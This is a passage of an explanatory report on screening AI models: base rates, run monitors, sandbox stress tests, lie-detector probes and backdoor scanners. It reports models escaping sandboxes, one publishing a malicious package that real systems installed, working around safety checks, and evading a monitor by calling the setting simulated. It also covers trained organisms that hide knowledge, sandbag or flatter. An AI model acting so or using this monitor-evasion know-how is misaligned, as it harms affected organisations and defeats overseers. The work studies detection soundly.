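Unlike employees, models can inherit a defect from a shared base model. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 models come from one base model with a backdoor, and the backdoor survives fine-tuning in 400 of them. The base rate is then 4 percent, and about 17 percent of positives are correct. If a harmless oddity in a popular base model sets off the test, many of the models derived from it may also fail. One attacker can also upload hundreds of bad models in a day, so last year's base rate may be a poor guide to this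 year's. A host that knows where its models came from can test those from the most doubtful sources first, which would raise the base rate among the models tested.

Even if a model passes a screening test, models trained from it may fail. When Anthropic simulated an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, Claude Opus 4.8 and seven other Claude models never carried out the attack. But a variant of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in its tasks carried it out in 38 percent of runs.

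Counts of malicious files in public collections do not give the base rate for hidden behaviour. Some model file formats can contain code that runs when a user loads the file, and a scanner can look for that code. A learned behaviour is spread across the model's weights, so there may be no suspicious code to find. A scanner can therefore pass a file whose model has a backdoor and flag one whose model behaves well.

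One incident involved both a malicious file and a learned behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a hacking exercise in which the company told Claude Mythos 5 that it had no internet access, although a configuration error had left the connection open. The model wrote a malicious software package and published it on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and fifteen real systems installed it. PyPI's security systems automatically removed the package in less than an hour, but Anthropic's tests before the model's release had not revealed how far it would go to complete such a task.

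### Millions of runs of one model

An operator can also screen a model's individual runs, each a single conversation or task. Suppose a model completes ten million runs and does something seriously harmful in one per million, or 10 in all. A monitor with a sensitivity of 73 percent and a false positive rate of 1 percent would flag about seven of the harmful runs and about 100,000 harmless ones.

An alarm from this monitor multiplies the odds of a bad run by 73, while failing the hypothetical polygraph multiplies the odds of guilt by five. But only about one alarm in 13,700 is correct. For half of the alarms to be correct, the monitor could flag only about seven of every ten million harmless runs.

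A correct alarm is much more useful here than in employee screening, however. An agency that catches one spy learns little about the next employee, but all ten million runs came from the same weights, so investigators who confirm one harmful act learn something about every copy of the model. The finding can also apply to more than one product. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 as the same underlying model with different safeguards. A harmful tendency found in Mythos is therefore present in Fable too, though Fable's stricter safeguards might block it.

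The developer therefore needs to confirm only one of the 10 bad runs. If the monitor's misses are independent, the chance that it flags none of them is about two in a million. They may not be independent, because a model that justifies a harmful act in the same way each time may get past the monitor each time. Finding a true alarm among the false ones is harder. Investigators who read the alarms in random order would on average reach the first true one after about 12,500, and would then have to recognise it.

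### A rare act and a rare model

One bad run per million could also come from a single bad model in a large collection. Suppose 10,000 fine-tuned models handle 1,000 runs each. One model misbehaves in 1 percent of its runs, and the others never misbehave. This again makes about 10 bad runs in 10 million.

Suppose a tester watches 500 ordinary runs of every model and can recognise a harmful act. The bad fine-tuned model has a 99.3 percent chance of misbehaving at least once in those runs. A single model that handled all ten million runs and misbehaved once in a million would have about a 1 in 2,000 chance.

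The remedies differ too. If one of 10,000 fine-tuned models is bad, the company can withdraw it and leave the other 9,999 in use. When every copy of a widely used model has the same rare fault, the developer has no clean copy to switch to and must retrain the model or find a way to block the act.

The bad fine-tuned model is like a spy in a laboratory, the one among thousands who differs from the rest. Copies of the widely used model are like a workforce of identical people who would all betray a secret under the same very unusual circumstances. Testing more of them under ordinary circumstances would do little to reveal this.

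### Why a stress test does not give the base rate

Developers look for rare faults with stress tests, which put a model in situations chosen to bring out bad behaviour, because a sample of ordinary interactions would need to be very large to catch them. *Section 4a*, an outline of part of Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that early versions of the model broke rules and then hid it in under 0.001 percent of interactions. Anthropic's automated audit of the model ran 2,300 sessions. If those had been a random sample of ordinary interactions, the chance of seeing even one such case would have been about 2 percent at most.

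When testers choose the situations, the results don't show how often the behaviour occurs in normal use. In November 2026 Anthropic published results from a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, that it had deliberately weakened. Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for Mythos 5 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, also describes the improvement as one seen in controlled tests.

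The 3.1 percent is a share of the scenarios Anthropic chose. To estimate how often the model would leave a sandbox in real use, someone would also need to know how often similar conditions arise:

rate in deployment = share of runs with those conditions × share of those runs in which the model misbehaves

At a rate of 3.1 percent, ten million runs would include about three escapes if such conditions arose in one run in 100,000, and about 3,100 if they arose in one run in 100. The sandbox results also don't show how likely Mythos 5.2 is to have a hidden goal, since a model may leave a sandbox simply to finish its task.

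Comparing models on the same scenarios is safer, and the fall from 39 to 3.1 percent is good evidence that the newer model behaves better under those conditions. Other conditions can give different figures. In another set of scenarios, which Anthropic designed so that no model could finish the task without probing or breaking the sandbox, Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59 percent of runs and Mythos 5.1 in none. Yet Anthropic reported in its account of Mythos 5.1 that an outside partner saw the model exploit a sandbox flaw to read files outside its environment.

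The simulated hacking exercise produced even higher rates. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 33 percent and Opus 5 in 31 percent. Anthropic warns that an automated auditor was trying to provoke the models, which probably raised the rates. Anthropic also says it doesn't know how often such conditions arise in deployment.

Evaluation awareness makes it even harder to predict behaviour in real use from test results. A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual, so that the test understates the danger. It might also behave worse because it thinks the victims are imaginary. Whenever one of the three models took a severely harmful action in the hacking exercise, it correctly treated at least part of the situation as fake in its written reasoning.

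In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, argue that testers should not dismiss harmful acts for this reason. They found that Mythos 5 often attacked targets even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. They recommend treating such acts as important evidence that training has failed, even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This is a persuasive argument that such acts can reveal a fault, but it doesn't show that they would be as common in real use as in a simulation.

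Even the direction of the error is uncertain for Mythos 5.2. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites the company's report on the model, which says that in 43 percent of audit transcripts, an analysis of the model's internal activity linked awareness of being tested to a choice the model made. cheema objects that the company gives little or no estimate of whether that awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

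### What developers' searches have found

Real records avoid some of these problems. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and reached Hugging Face's working systems. Anthropic responded by searching 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests. Later that month it reported that in six runs, from three incidents, a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The incident with the booby-trapped package was one of the three.

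The company later found that this search had missed a group of transcripts containing a fourth incident. It then searched about 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other internal work. The first stage flagged 9.2 million, or 1.9 percent, which Claude then reviewed. According to Anthropic, this search found the same four incidents, involving seven runs in all, and nothing else as serious.

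That is one confirmed run for every 1.3 million transcripts flagged. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and most internet access is harmless, so the other flags were not false accusations. The equivalent in employee screening would be a list of everyone who had travelled abroad, used to decide whose records to read. The false positive rate of a test for misconduct therefore cannot be calculated from these figures.

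The rate of seven runs in 481 million, or about one in 69 million, is also not the base rate for Claude in public use. All seven runs came from hacking exercises built by one outside partner, in which Claude had internet access by mistake and ran without its usual safeguards against hacking. In another set of tests, the UK AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 a hacking challenge with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, or about one in five.

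Less serious misconduct is more common. Anthropic estimates that in about 0.025 percent of Mythos 5's training episodes, or one in 4,000, the model did something reckless, dishonest or destructive and excused it on the grounds that the setting was simulated. Anthropic also reported that internal monitoring found Mythos 5.1 working around safety checks in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored completions. Both figures come from monitors, so they exclude whatever the monitors missed. If the true rate were one in 10,000, the monitor with 73 percent sensitivity and a 1 percent false positive rate would raise about 730 correct alarms and 100,000 false ones in ten million runs.

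Anthropic also ran one of its existing monitors on the transcript of the booby-trapped package, and the monitor flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described the setting as simulated, which led the monitor to classify the actions as allowed. When the company removed the reasoning and ran the monitor on the rest of the transcript, the monitor flagged about 50 percent of the actions.

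The classifiers that normally block hacking requests to Claude did better, flagging more than 40 percent of the steps in each of the three incidents Anthropic tested. But Anthropic does not use them in hacking exercises, because they flag so much there. They flag the instructions for an exercise before the model has done anything, so their flagging all three incidents is little evidence that they can distinguish a dangerous run from an ordinary one.

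## How AI lie detectors perform on lies they were not built for

The calculations for AI so far have assumed that a test is equally accurate in every setting. The National Research Council doubted this for the polygraph, but nobody could measure any loss of accuracy among real employees because nobody knew which of them were lying. AI researchers can measure it by making a model lie thousands of times in one way, building a detector from those lies, and testing it on models that lie in other ways. The groups that have done this since 2025 have mostly found a steep fall in accuracy, and in some tests the detector did worse than guessing.

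### How the detectors work

A language model processes text in small pieces, mostly words and parts of words, and computes a long list of numbers for each one. These numbers are its internal activity. A typical probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Researchers use labelled examples to choose weights that give lies higher scores than honest answers.

One of the two probes that Cooney and colleagues tested was the Apollo probe, named after Apollo Research, the group that developed it. To train it, researchers put the same factual statement after two instructions. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual wording of the first as "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world." The second says "deceptive" instead of "honest". The researchers cut the statement off early, for example at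 "The blue whale is the", so that the two examples differ only in the instruction. The probe therefore learns what the model's activity looks like when the model has been told to deceive.

Cooney and colleagues designed the other probe, called did-you-lie. They asked models which country a famous city is in, and told them to answer honestly, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then deny it. They then asked each model whether it had just lied, and trained the probe on the model's internal activity as it answered yes or no. Because some models that had lied answered no, the probe could not detect lies from the answer alone.

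The unrelated-questions classifier, which follows a 2023 method by Pacchiardi and colleagues, needs no access to the model's internal activity. After the model gives the answer under test, the tester asks it 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions and records how strongly it leans towards "yes" or "no" on each. The classifier looks for a pattern in those 50 numbers that is more common after a lie.

The fourth detector is a judge model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. It reads the other model's answer and the reasoning written before it, with any instruction to lie removed from the text. It then rates its confidence that the other model lied from 0 to 10, and a rating of 8 or more counts as a positive. For the other three detectors, the researchers set the threshold so that it flagged 1 percent of the model's answers to a standard set of ordinary requests.

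### From prompted lies to trained ones

Cooney and colleagues first told 31 models to lie about trivia questions whose answers the models knew. They used 64 prompts to induce lying, with methods that included pressure and role-play. Half of the prompts included an instruction to keep up the lie if challenged. All four detectors tended to work better on more capable models.

The researchers then trained 13 model organisms of seven types. One type hides the fact that it knows the user's gender, and another deliberately gets maths questions wrong when they are in English. Others invent academic citations or overpraise the work of users who seem to be Anthropic researchers. The testers asked each model about its hidden behaviour, and also asked control questions it had no reason to lie about, such as whether the gender model knew the user's hair colour. These are the median results for the three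 detectors that do not read the model's reasoning.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained models | Accuracy index, prompted lies | Accuracy index, trained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-you-lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Cooney and colleagues say the figures for prompted lies come from the two base models they used to make the organisms. Their separate results for those two models differ somewhat from these figures: 0.93 and 0.88 for the did-you-lie probe, and 0.76 and 0.80 for the unrelated questions. Using the separate results, the did-you-lie probe's loss of accuracy is larger than in the table and the unrelated-questions classifier's is smaller, but both are still large.

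Balanced accuracy fell further than the accuracy index partly because the threshold was in the wrong place. Under the binormal model, the pair of bell curves used earlier for the polygraph, a test with an index of 0.75 can reach a balanced accuracy of about 0.68 with the best threshold. The Apollo probe scored only 0.52 because its threshold was chosen on ordinary requests and did not suit questions about hidden behaviour. A tester could correct the threshold only with examples of the lies they want to detect, which someone screening for an unknown fault does not have.

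The detectors also failed for different reasons. Cooney and colleagues told an ordinary model to hide what it knew about the user's gender. The Apollo probe and the unrelated-questions classifier again performed close to chance, so they failed on this kind of lie even when the model had not been trained to tell it. The did-you-lie probe scored 0.85 on the prompted model, which suggests that training the model to lie had weakened this probe.

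The judge did best on the trained models, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, although it had scored 0.97 and 0.95 on their base models when those lied on instruction. Its lead comes partly from how the researchers chose the cases. To be sure that a model was lying, they kept only answers where its written reasoning showed that it knew the truth, and the judge reads that reasoning. Field studies of the polygraph have a similar bias when they use only cases that ended in a confession. The judge is also of little use without reasoning to read. On four older models that answer without first writing out their reasoning, it scored between 0.52 and 0.60, even for prompted lies.

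These results come from model organisms that the researchers made by training two closely related models, each on its own prompted behaviour. A hidden aim that arose by accident during training might be easier or harder to detect.

### A corrected detection rate

Cooney and colleagues also rechecked a well-known 2025 result from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who reported that the Apollo probe caught at least 96 percent of lies at a false positive rate of 1 percent. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this figure only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The published method averages the probe's scores over each honest answer and sets the threshold so that 1 percent of these averages exceed it. The code instead pooled the scores for individual words from all the answers and set the threshold so that 1 percent of the words exceeded it. With the threshold set as the method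 describes, the probe caught 73.2 percent of the lies in a role-playing test.

The correction weakens the evidence from a pass more than the evidence from a positive. A positive now multiplies the odds of a lie by 73, down from 96, and a pass divides them by less than four, down from about 25.

### Other kinds of lie

In 2025 Kretschmar and colleagues published Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest answers from four models. Its seven datasets, described in *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026), cover different kinds of lie. On most of them, probes trained on honest and deceptive instructions had a balanced accuracy close to chance. In the hardest dataset, users who say they intend harm ask about hazardous subjects, and the model falsely claims not to know the answer. On this dataset, the standard probe for one model, Llama 3.3 70B, had an accuracy index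 of 0.12, meaning it nearly always scored the honest answer higher than the lie.

Reversing the probe's verdicts would not make it a good lie detector, though it would for a polygraph that scored 0.12. The probe correctly detects other kinds of lie, so a tester who does not know which kind to expect cannot tell when to reverse its verdicts.

In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) tested six probe designs on four of the datasets, using the model Mistral Small. Each design's average index was between 0.41 and 0.48. When they trained a probe on half of each dataset and tested it on the other half, the average rose to 0.93. The model's activity therefore does differ between lies and honest answers, but a probe trained on one kind of lie does not detect the difference in another kind.

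Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained probes on answers from models told to lie about simple facts. With the most data and the fullest access to the models' activity, the average index was 0.99 on new examples of the same kind of lie and 0.67 on other kinds. Training on more examples of the first kind usually made the probes slightly worse on the others, probably because they learned details specific to that kind of lie.

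*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) found much the same with a different method. In work for Anthropic's fellowship programme, the team collected about 200,000 examples from 12 settings. In one, the model believed that playing chess too well would lead to its deletion. In another, it agreed with a user's mistaken opinion. The team trained Google's Gemma 3 models to read a conversation and answer whether they had lied in it. Training raised the index from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie it included, but only to between 0.70 and 0.75 on other kinds, where it levelled off. Training on more kinds of lie together did not help.

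A few detectors did work on lies they were not trained on. One was trained on models that denied being able to interpret pictures made of text characters, and it also worked on models that played chess badly on purpose. In both cases, the model pretended to lack an ability. Detectors trained on factual lies did not work on role-play. Hopkins and colleagues concluded that superficial similarity between settings predicted success better than the categories of lie they had defined.

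### Simply asking

A much larger model did better without any special training. Hopkins and colleagues asked Qwen3-235B whether a conversation contained a lie, and it scored between 0.98 and 0.99. Smaller models performed close to chance. Models of every size were better at detecting another AI's lies than their own, perhaps because a model playing a role stays in character. According to Al Zami and colleagues, the winning entry in one track of a 2026 lie-detection contest also relied on the suspect model's own judgement of what it had said.

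These scores are not directly comparable with those of the trained detectors, because they come from a different and much larger model. In some of the settings, the conversation also began with an instruction to lie, which makes the lie obvious to anyone who reads that instruction. More importantly, nobody had trained these models to keep a secret, and asking a model whether it lied, like interviewing a person during a polygraph examination, works best when the subject is willing to confess.

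An honest model may also confess falsely. Cooney and colleagues put 22 yes-or-no questions about aims and training to an unaltered Llama 3.3 70B, and it gave false confessions in reply to four. It answered yes when asked whether it had a hidden objective, but no when asked whether it had a secret one. It also confessed falsely in reply to about a fifth of the questions about four faults it did not have. The newer base models that the researchers used for their organisms did this at most 2.5 percent of the time.

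### What the detectors respond to

The polygraph responds to arousal, which has causes other than lying. Similarly, if every lie in a probe's training examples follows an instruction to deceive, the probe may learn to detect the instruction instead of the lie.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested this with simple sums. They asked a model for 7 + 6 and told it to put the answer in square brackets. They then compared the wrong answer "[11]", which obeys the formatting instruction, with the right answer "(13)", which does not. All but one of the earlier probes they tried usually rated the right answer as more of a lie. These probes seem to have learned to recognise disobedience, probably because a model's training teaches it to be honest, so that lying is normally a way of breaking the rules.

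The same researchers had models answer as characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. The did-you-lie probe had an index of 0.90 when the true answers came from an ordinary assistant and the false ones from the character. The index fell to 0.33 when both answers followed the flat-earther instruction, so that the instruction no longer distinguished true answers from false ones. This test is artificial because the model would not normally give the true answer after that instruction. But von Klinski and colleagues also built a probe from examples in which the truthful answer breaks the instructions, and it scored 0.98 on the same test, so better training examples can remove at least some of these errors.

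Wording can also cause a detector to err. Al Zami and colleagues found that, among the denials of hazardous knowledge, 78 lies and 112 honest answers were the same sentence, "I do not know the answer." They had built detectors by comparing a model's activity when it played deceptive characters and when it played honest ones. On Llama, these detectors separated the lies from the honest denials no better than randomly chosen measurements did. Another detector, based on the difference between questions the model can answer and questions nobody can, separated them clearly on two of the four models and narrowly on a third.

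### When the tester knows what to look for

A tester who knows what kind of lie to expect can build a detector for it. Natarajan and colleagues tested a general-purpose probe on ten datasets and got an average index of 0.689. They also built probes for particular kinds of deception, such as concealment or lying under pressure. When they used whichever probe worked best on each dataset, the average rose to 0.797, but this figure is inflated because they chose the best probe after seeing the results. Probes trained on part of a dataset and tested on the rest scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets.

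This is the closest AI research has come to the difference between a specific-incident test and screening. An investigator who suspects that a model is concealing one particular thing may be able to collect suitable examples and train a probe on them, but someone screening a new model for any hidden aim has no such examples. Training on a wider range of deception is not a reliable substitute. When Cooney and colleagues trained the Apollo probe on the varied examples from Natarajan's group, its median balanced accuracy on prompted lies fell from 0.84 to 0.81.

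*Telling FIBS* (2026) provides the best evidence that much broader training can help. Its probe, trained on 163,016 conversations of 28 kinds, scored a median index of 0.94 on the seven types of organism that Cooney and colleagues had built, compared with 0.75 for the did-you-lie probe. However, the comparison favours the new probe because it covers only the organisms built on the newer of the two base models, and only lies that a judge had already spotted in the written reasoning. The new probe also had access to that reasoning when it scored the answer, so it may partly have been detecting that the model had just written down its plan to lie. The new probe did slightly worse than the did-you-lie probe on the organism that deliberately fails at maths.

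### Deciding what counts as a lie

All these figures depend on someone having correctly labelled each answer as a lie or not. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind argue that researchers do not yet have enough examples they can label with confidence. Their main concern is strategic deception, in which a model tries to make someone believe something false to achieve an aim.

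A false statement may be only a trained reflex, as already noted for model organisms, or it may be part of a role-play. When Smith and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the part of a secret service agent covering up a security breach, it replied with the lie but also narrated its own posture and tone of voice, as if writing a story. It is hard to say that a model is trying to deceive anyone when it seems to treat the scene as fiction.

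A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Gemini was told that it was Qwen, a rival model, it kept to this so firmly that Smith and colleagues thought its belief about itself had changed. If so, Gemini was being honest when it gave the wrong name, and a test that counted the answer as a lie would mark a detector wrong for correctly classifying it as honest.

Security screening has a similar problem when an employee who forgot to turn on the secure screen saver must decide whether that was a violation. An agency could settle this by writing a clearer rule. AI researchers can write definitions too, and von Klinski and colleagues count anything that contradicts the ordinary assistant's beliefs as a lie, even in role-play. But researchers who apply a definition must still find out what a particular model believes at a given moment, whereas an employee usually knows whether they turned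 on the screen saver.

Wrong labels can make a good detector look bad. Hopkins and colleagues changed about a quarter of their labels after using GPT-5 to check them. Cooney and colleagues had a model check one of the Liars' Bench datasets, in which models choose wrong answers to hazardous multiple-choice questions. The checking model marked the answer key as wrong for 34 percent of the supposed lies and 13 percent of the supposed honest answers. If all the disputed labels were wrong, a perfect detector would have a measured balanced accuracy of only 76.5 percent.

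Bad labels can't explain all of the failures, though. Random labeling errors pull the accuracy index towards 0.5, so they can't produce an index of 0.12. Moustafa and colleagues also trained a probe on the denials of hazardous knowledge, and it reached 0.94 or more on that dataset, which would be impossible if the labels were mostly noise.

Researchers can avoid some doubtful labels by accepting only lies that a model admits in its written reasoning, as Cooney and colleagues did. Smith and colleagues think this approach is sound for current models but warn that it excludes any lie the model does not admit there. A detector might therefore do well on every available test and still miss a model that keeps its plans out of its written reasoning.

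### Where the likeness to the polygraph ends

Researchers have tested both the polygraph and AI lie detectors mainly on cases that are easier than the ones that matter most, and the AI results resemble the spectrum effect in medicine. But the National Research Council expected the polygraph to lose accuracy mainly because screening questions are vague, whereas the questions in the AI experiments stayed specific. "Do you know whether I am male or female?" is as specific as a question about a bomb. The experiments instead changed the kind of lie, or how the model had come to tell it.

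None of these experiments kept the lie the same while making the question vaguer. A researcher could do this with the model that hides the user's gender, by asking it about gender in one test and whether it is hiding anything in another. The false confessions from Llama suggest that general questions might cause errors, but Llama also confessed falsely to specific faults. The AI results are therefore good evidence that a detector can lose much of its accuracy on unfamiliar cases, but not evidence of how much accuracy the polygraph loses when an examiner asks about a whole career instead of a single event.

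### The two effects side by side

The fall in the Apollo probe's index from 0.91 to 0.75 can be compared directly with a fall in the base rate. Under the binormal model, a test with an index of 0.91 that catches 80 percent of lies flags 14.6 percent of honest answers. To catch the same share of lies, a test with an index of 0.75 has to flag 45.5 percent of honest answers, about three times as many. The table gives the number of false alarms for each lie caught, with the share of flagged answers that are lies in brackets.

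| Base rate | A = 0.91 | A = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.18 (85%) | 0.57 (64%) |
| 1 in 10 | 1.6 (38%) | 5.1 (16%) |
| 1 in 1,000 | 182 (0.5%) | 569 (0.2%) |

As with the polygraph, the base rate has a much larger effect than the loss of accuracy. When the share of answers that are lies falls from 1 in 2 to 1 in 1,000, the number of false alarms per lie caught is multiplied by 999, while the loss of accuracy multiplies it by about three. The loss of accuracy is also limited, because a test that flags 14.6 percent of honest answers could at worst flag all of them, about seven times as many, whereas the base rate can keep falling to one in a million or lower.

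For a company testing a few leading models, the effects of the low base rate and the loss of accuracy are closer in size. If the chance of a hidden aim is 1 in 10, there are nine times as many false alarms per correct detection as there would be at an even chance, and the loss of accuracy triples that number. A positive result has a 38 percent chance of being right with the more accurate test, but only 16 percent with the less accurate one. A developer who relied on the accuracy measured on familiar lies would overestimate this chance by more than a factor of two.

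The loss of accuracy also matters more at the strict thresholds an operator needs to monitor millions of runs. Under the binormal model, a test that flags 1 percent of honest answers would catch 33 percent of lies at an index of 0.91 and 8.5 percent at 0.75. Al Zami and colleagues tested six detectors on the Liars' Bench models, allowing each to flag 1 percent of the honest answers in every dataset, and none caught more than 47 percent of the lies on any model.

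## How scanners for planted behaviour treat models that are clean

A lie detector tests one answer at a time, but a company that hosts thousands of other people's models needs to assess each model as a whole. It can use a scanner, a program that examines a model for signs of a backdoor. Almost every model the company scans will be clean, so the number of false alarms depends on how often the scanner flags clean models. But most of the published evidence is about the backdoors that scanners catch.

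### The TrojAI programme

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for the US intelligence services, began the TrojAI programme in 2020. It aimed to find out whether someone who receives a finished model without its training data can tell if the model has a backdoor. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe the results in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the programme's final report.

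In the early rounds, the testers put a small coloured shape on some pictures of traffic signs, changed the labels on those pictures, and trained image classifiers on them. These classifiers classified ordinary signs correctly but misclassified signs with the shape. Later rounds used models that process text, malware detectors, and software agents that cross a grid while avoiding lava. Research teams wrote scanners, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology ran them on models the teams had never seen.

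The testers built 19,264 models, about half of them with a backdoor. An even split is convenient for comparing scanners, but it makes their output hard to apply to a public collection. In the first rounds, the programme scored the probability that a scanner gave for each model, and teams spent a lot of time calibrating these probabilities. Suppose a scanner that is well calibrated for an even split gives a model a 90 percent chance of having a backdoor. The evidence has then multiplied the odds by nine. In a collection where one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, the same evidence would give a chance of 0.9 percent.

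The programme later switched to the accuracy index, which does not set a threshold, so a company would have to choose one before using the scanner.

### Reading the weights and searching for the trigger

The teams developed two main kinds of scanner. One, weight analysis, calculates statistics from the suspect model's weights without running the model. These statistics include the weights' average, their extremes and measures of their overall structure. An ordinary classifier, trained on labelled examples of clean and poisoned models, then uses them to judge the suspect. This is fast, but it requires example models similar to the suspect, and it produces only a probability that the model is poisoned, without showing what the backdoor does.

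In trigger inversion, the scanner adjusts normal inputs step by step until the model's answer switches to a wrong one. It then checks whether the change that caused the switch looks like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues consider this arguably the most successful approach in the competition, although it needs much more computing power and works best when the trigger is small and always the same.

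Trigger inversion, which searches a model for triggers, can find apparent ones even in a clean model, because small, carefully chosen changes to a picture can make an untampered classifier misread it. The scanner therefore has to determine whether each suspected trigger was planted. One team trained a second classifier to do this, using the trigger's shape and colour and how reliably it changed the model's answers.

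Results varied widely from round to round. One team's weight-analysis scanner had an accuracy index of 0.99 on the first two sets of malware detectors, but 0.72 on the third and 0.75 on models that locate objects in pictures. On those same object-locating models, another weight-based method scored between 0.51 and 0.56, close to guessing, while the best trigger search reached 0.93. Three teams' trigger searches scored 0.61, 0.90 and 0.93 on one set of image classifiers from 2021.

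These differences matter a great deal in a large collection. The table applies the binormal model to the earlier example of 10,000 hosted models, 10 of which have a backdoor, with the threshold set to catch eight of the 10.

| Accuracy index | Share of clean models flagged | Clean models flagged | Share of flagged models with a backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.7% | 72 | 10% |
| 0.75 | 45.5% | 4,550 | 0.2% |
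| 0.72 | 50.7% | 5,060 | 0.2% |

With the best result, a company would have to investigate 80 models to find eight backdoors, which may be practical, but with the worst it would have to investigate half of its collection. A company with a new kind of model cannot know in advance which row applies. The 0.7 percent figure also comes mainly from the assumed bell curves, because the first malware round had only 120 hidden test models.

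### Scanners that learned their examples too well

In each round, the programme published labelled models for teams to learn from, but some scanners learned the peculiarities of those models instead of the general signs of a backdoor. One team's second, third and fourth submissions to an image round did very well on the published models and poorly on the hidden ones. Its next did worse on the published models but better on the hidden ones. The testers had also worried that teams might gradually fit their scanners to the hidden models through repeated submissions, but they found no sign of this.

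To see whether scanners worked on unfamiliar models, the testers took the scanners from three successive rounds of image classifiers and ran each one on the models from the other two rounds. One scanner that did well on its own round did poorly on both others. Another team's scanners transferred better with each round, and its last ones did well on one earlier round and reasonably well on the other. Adapting scanners to another type of model, such as one that processes text, usually took the teams a lot of new work.

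The testers compared rounds by an overall error score that combines missed backdoors with false alarms. The score therefore shows that scanners got worse on unfamiliar models, but not how many more clean models they flagged.

### Faults that nobody planted

Reese and colleagues report that false positives were a major problem throughout the programme. A poorly trained model may consistently misclassify one kind of object as another, and a scanner can easily mistake this for an attack. The testers therefore made their models as accurate as they could and trained them to resist adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that fool clean models. They left another 28,235 models out of the test sets because these were either not accurate enough or surplus. Even so, the teams had to write filters to remove false alarms, many of which came from ordinary errors.

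The clean models in TrojAI were thus better made than many that people upload to public collections. This is a likely source of the spectrum effect, because a scanner that can tell a poisoned model from a carefully trained clean one may still confuse it with a carelessly trained one. One way to measure the effect would be to run the scanners on the rejected models, if enough of them are clean.

The programme also studied what it called natural trojans, weaknesses that a model picks up by itself from misleading patterns in its training data. If nearly all the pictures of cows show them on grass, the model may learn to rely on the grass to recognise cows. An attacker who discovers such a weakness can use it much like a planted trigger.

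In one experiment, testers trained a model on more than a million satellite images to recognise about 60 kinds of place. Nobody had tampered with it. They then looked for circumstances, such as cloud cover or time of day, in which its error rate for a given kind of place changed sharply. For military facilities, the error rate on pictures taken between 8 and 9 in the morning differed from the rate at other times by 14 standard errors. The testers tried many time windows and reported the one with the largest difference, which exaggerates the effect, but that selection alone can't explain a difference this large.

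This does not show that scanners flag such models. Reese and colleagues suggest future work to test whether clean models with larger natural weaknesses produce more false positives.

A clean model with a natural trojan resembles the student whose Romanian roommate caused a false alarm on the espionage test. Both tests picked up something real, but not what the tester was looking for. The alarm is a false positive for a company looking for sabotage, but a useful discovery for one looking for any weakness an attacker could exploit. The TrojAI researchers found that some of their methods could help find and fix such flaws.

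The student could explain about the roommate, but a model's account of how it acquired a fault is unreliable. The company hosting the model usually doesn't have the training data that would settle the question.

### A clean model with an unfamiliar history

A scanner can also flag a model that has no fault at all. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a scanner for fine-tuned language models that compares the suspect model's weights with those of a trusted model. It measures how strongly the difference in weights acts on each token (a word or piece of a word) in the model's vocabulary. If someone has trained the model to respond to a trigger phrase, the tokens in that phrase should stand out.

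Most of the raw signal has nothing to do with backdoors. When Khilar ranked the vocabulary in this way for two unrelated clean models, the rankings had a correlation of 0.78, because both inherited the same structure from the model they were built on. The scanner therefore compares each token's score with its scores in a small group of clean models. With this correction, it ranked a piece of the real trigger first in all 14 ordinary backdoored models from two architectures. When the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", it ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens.

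Some token ranks first even in a clean model, so the scanner also needs a threshold. Khilar set it at the highest score among clean models held back for this purpose. This worked while all the models came from one training recipe. But two clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, scored 5 and 6 percent above the threshold. Khilar acknowledges that the original false positive rate was measured only on models with the same recipe.

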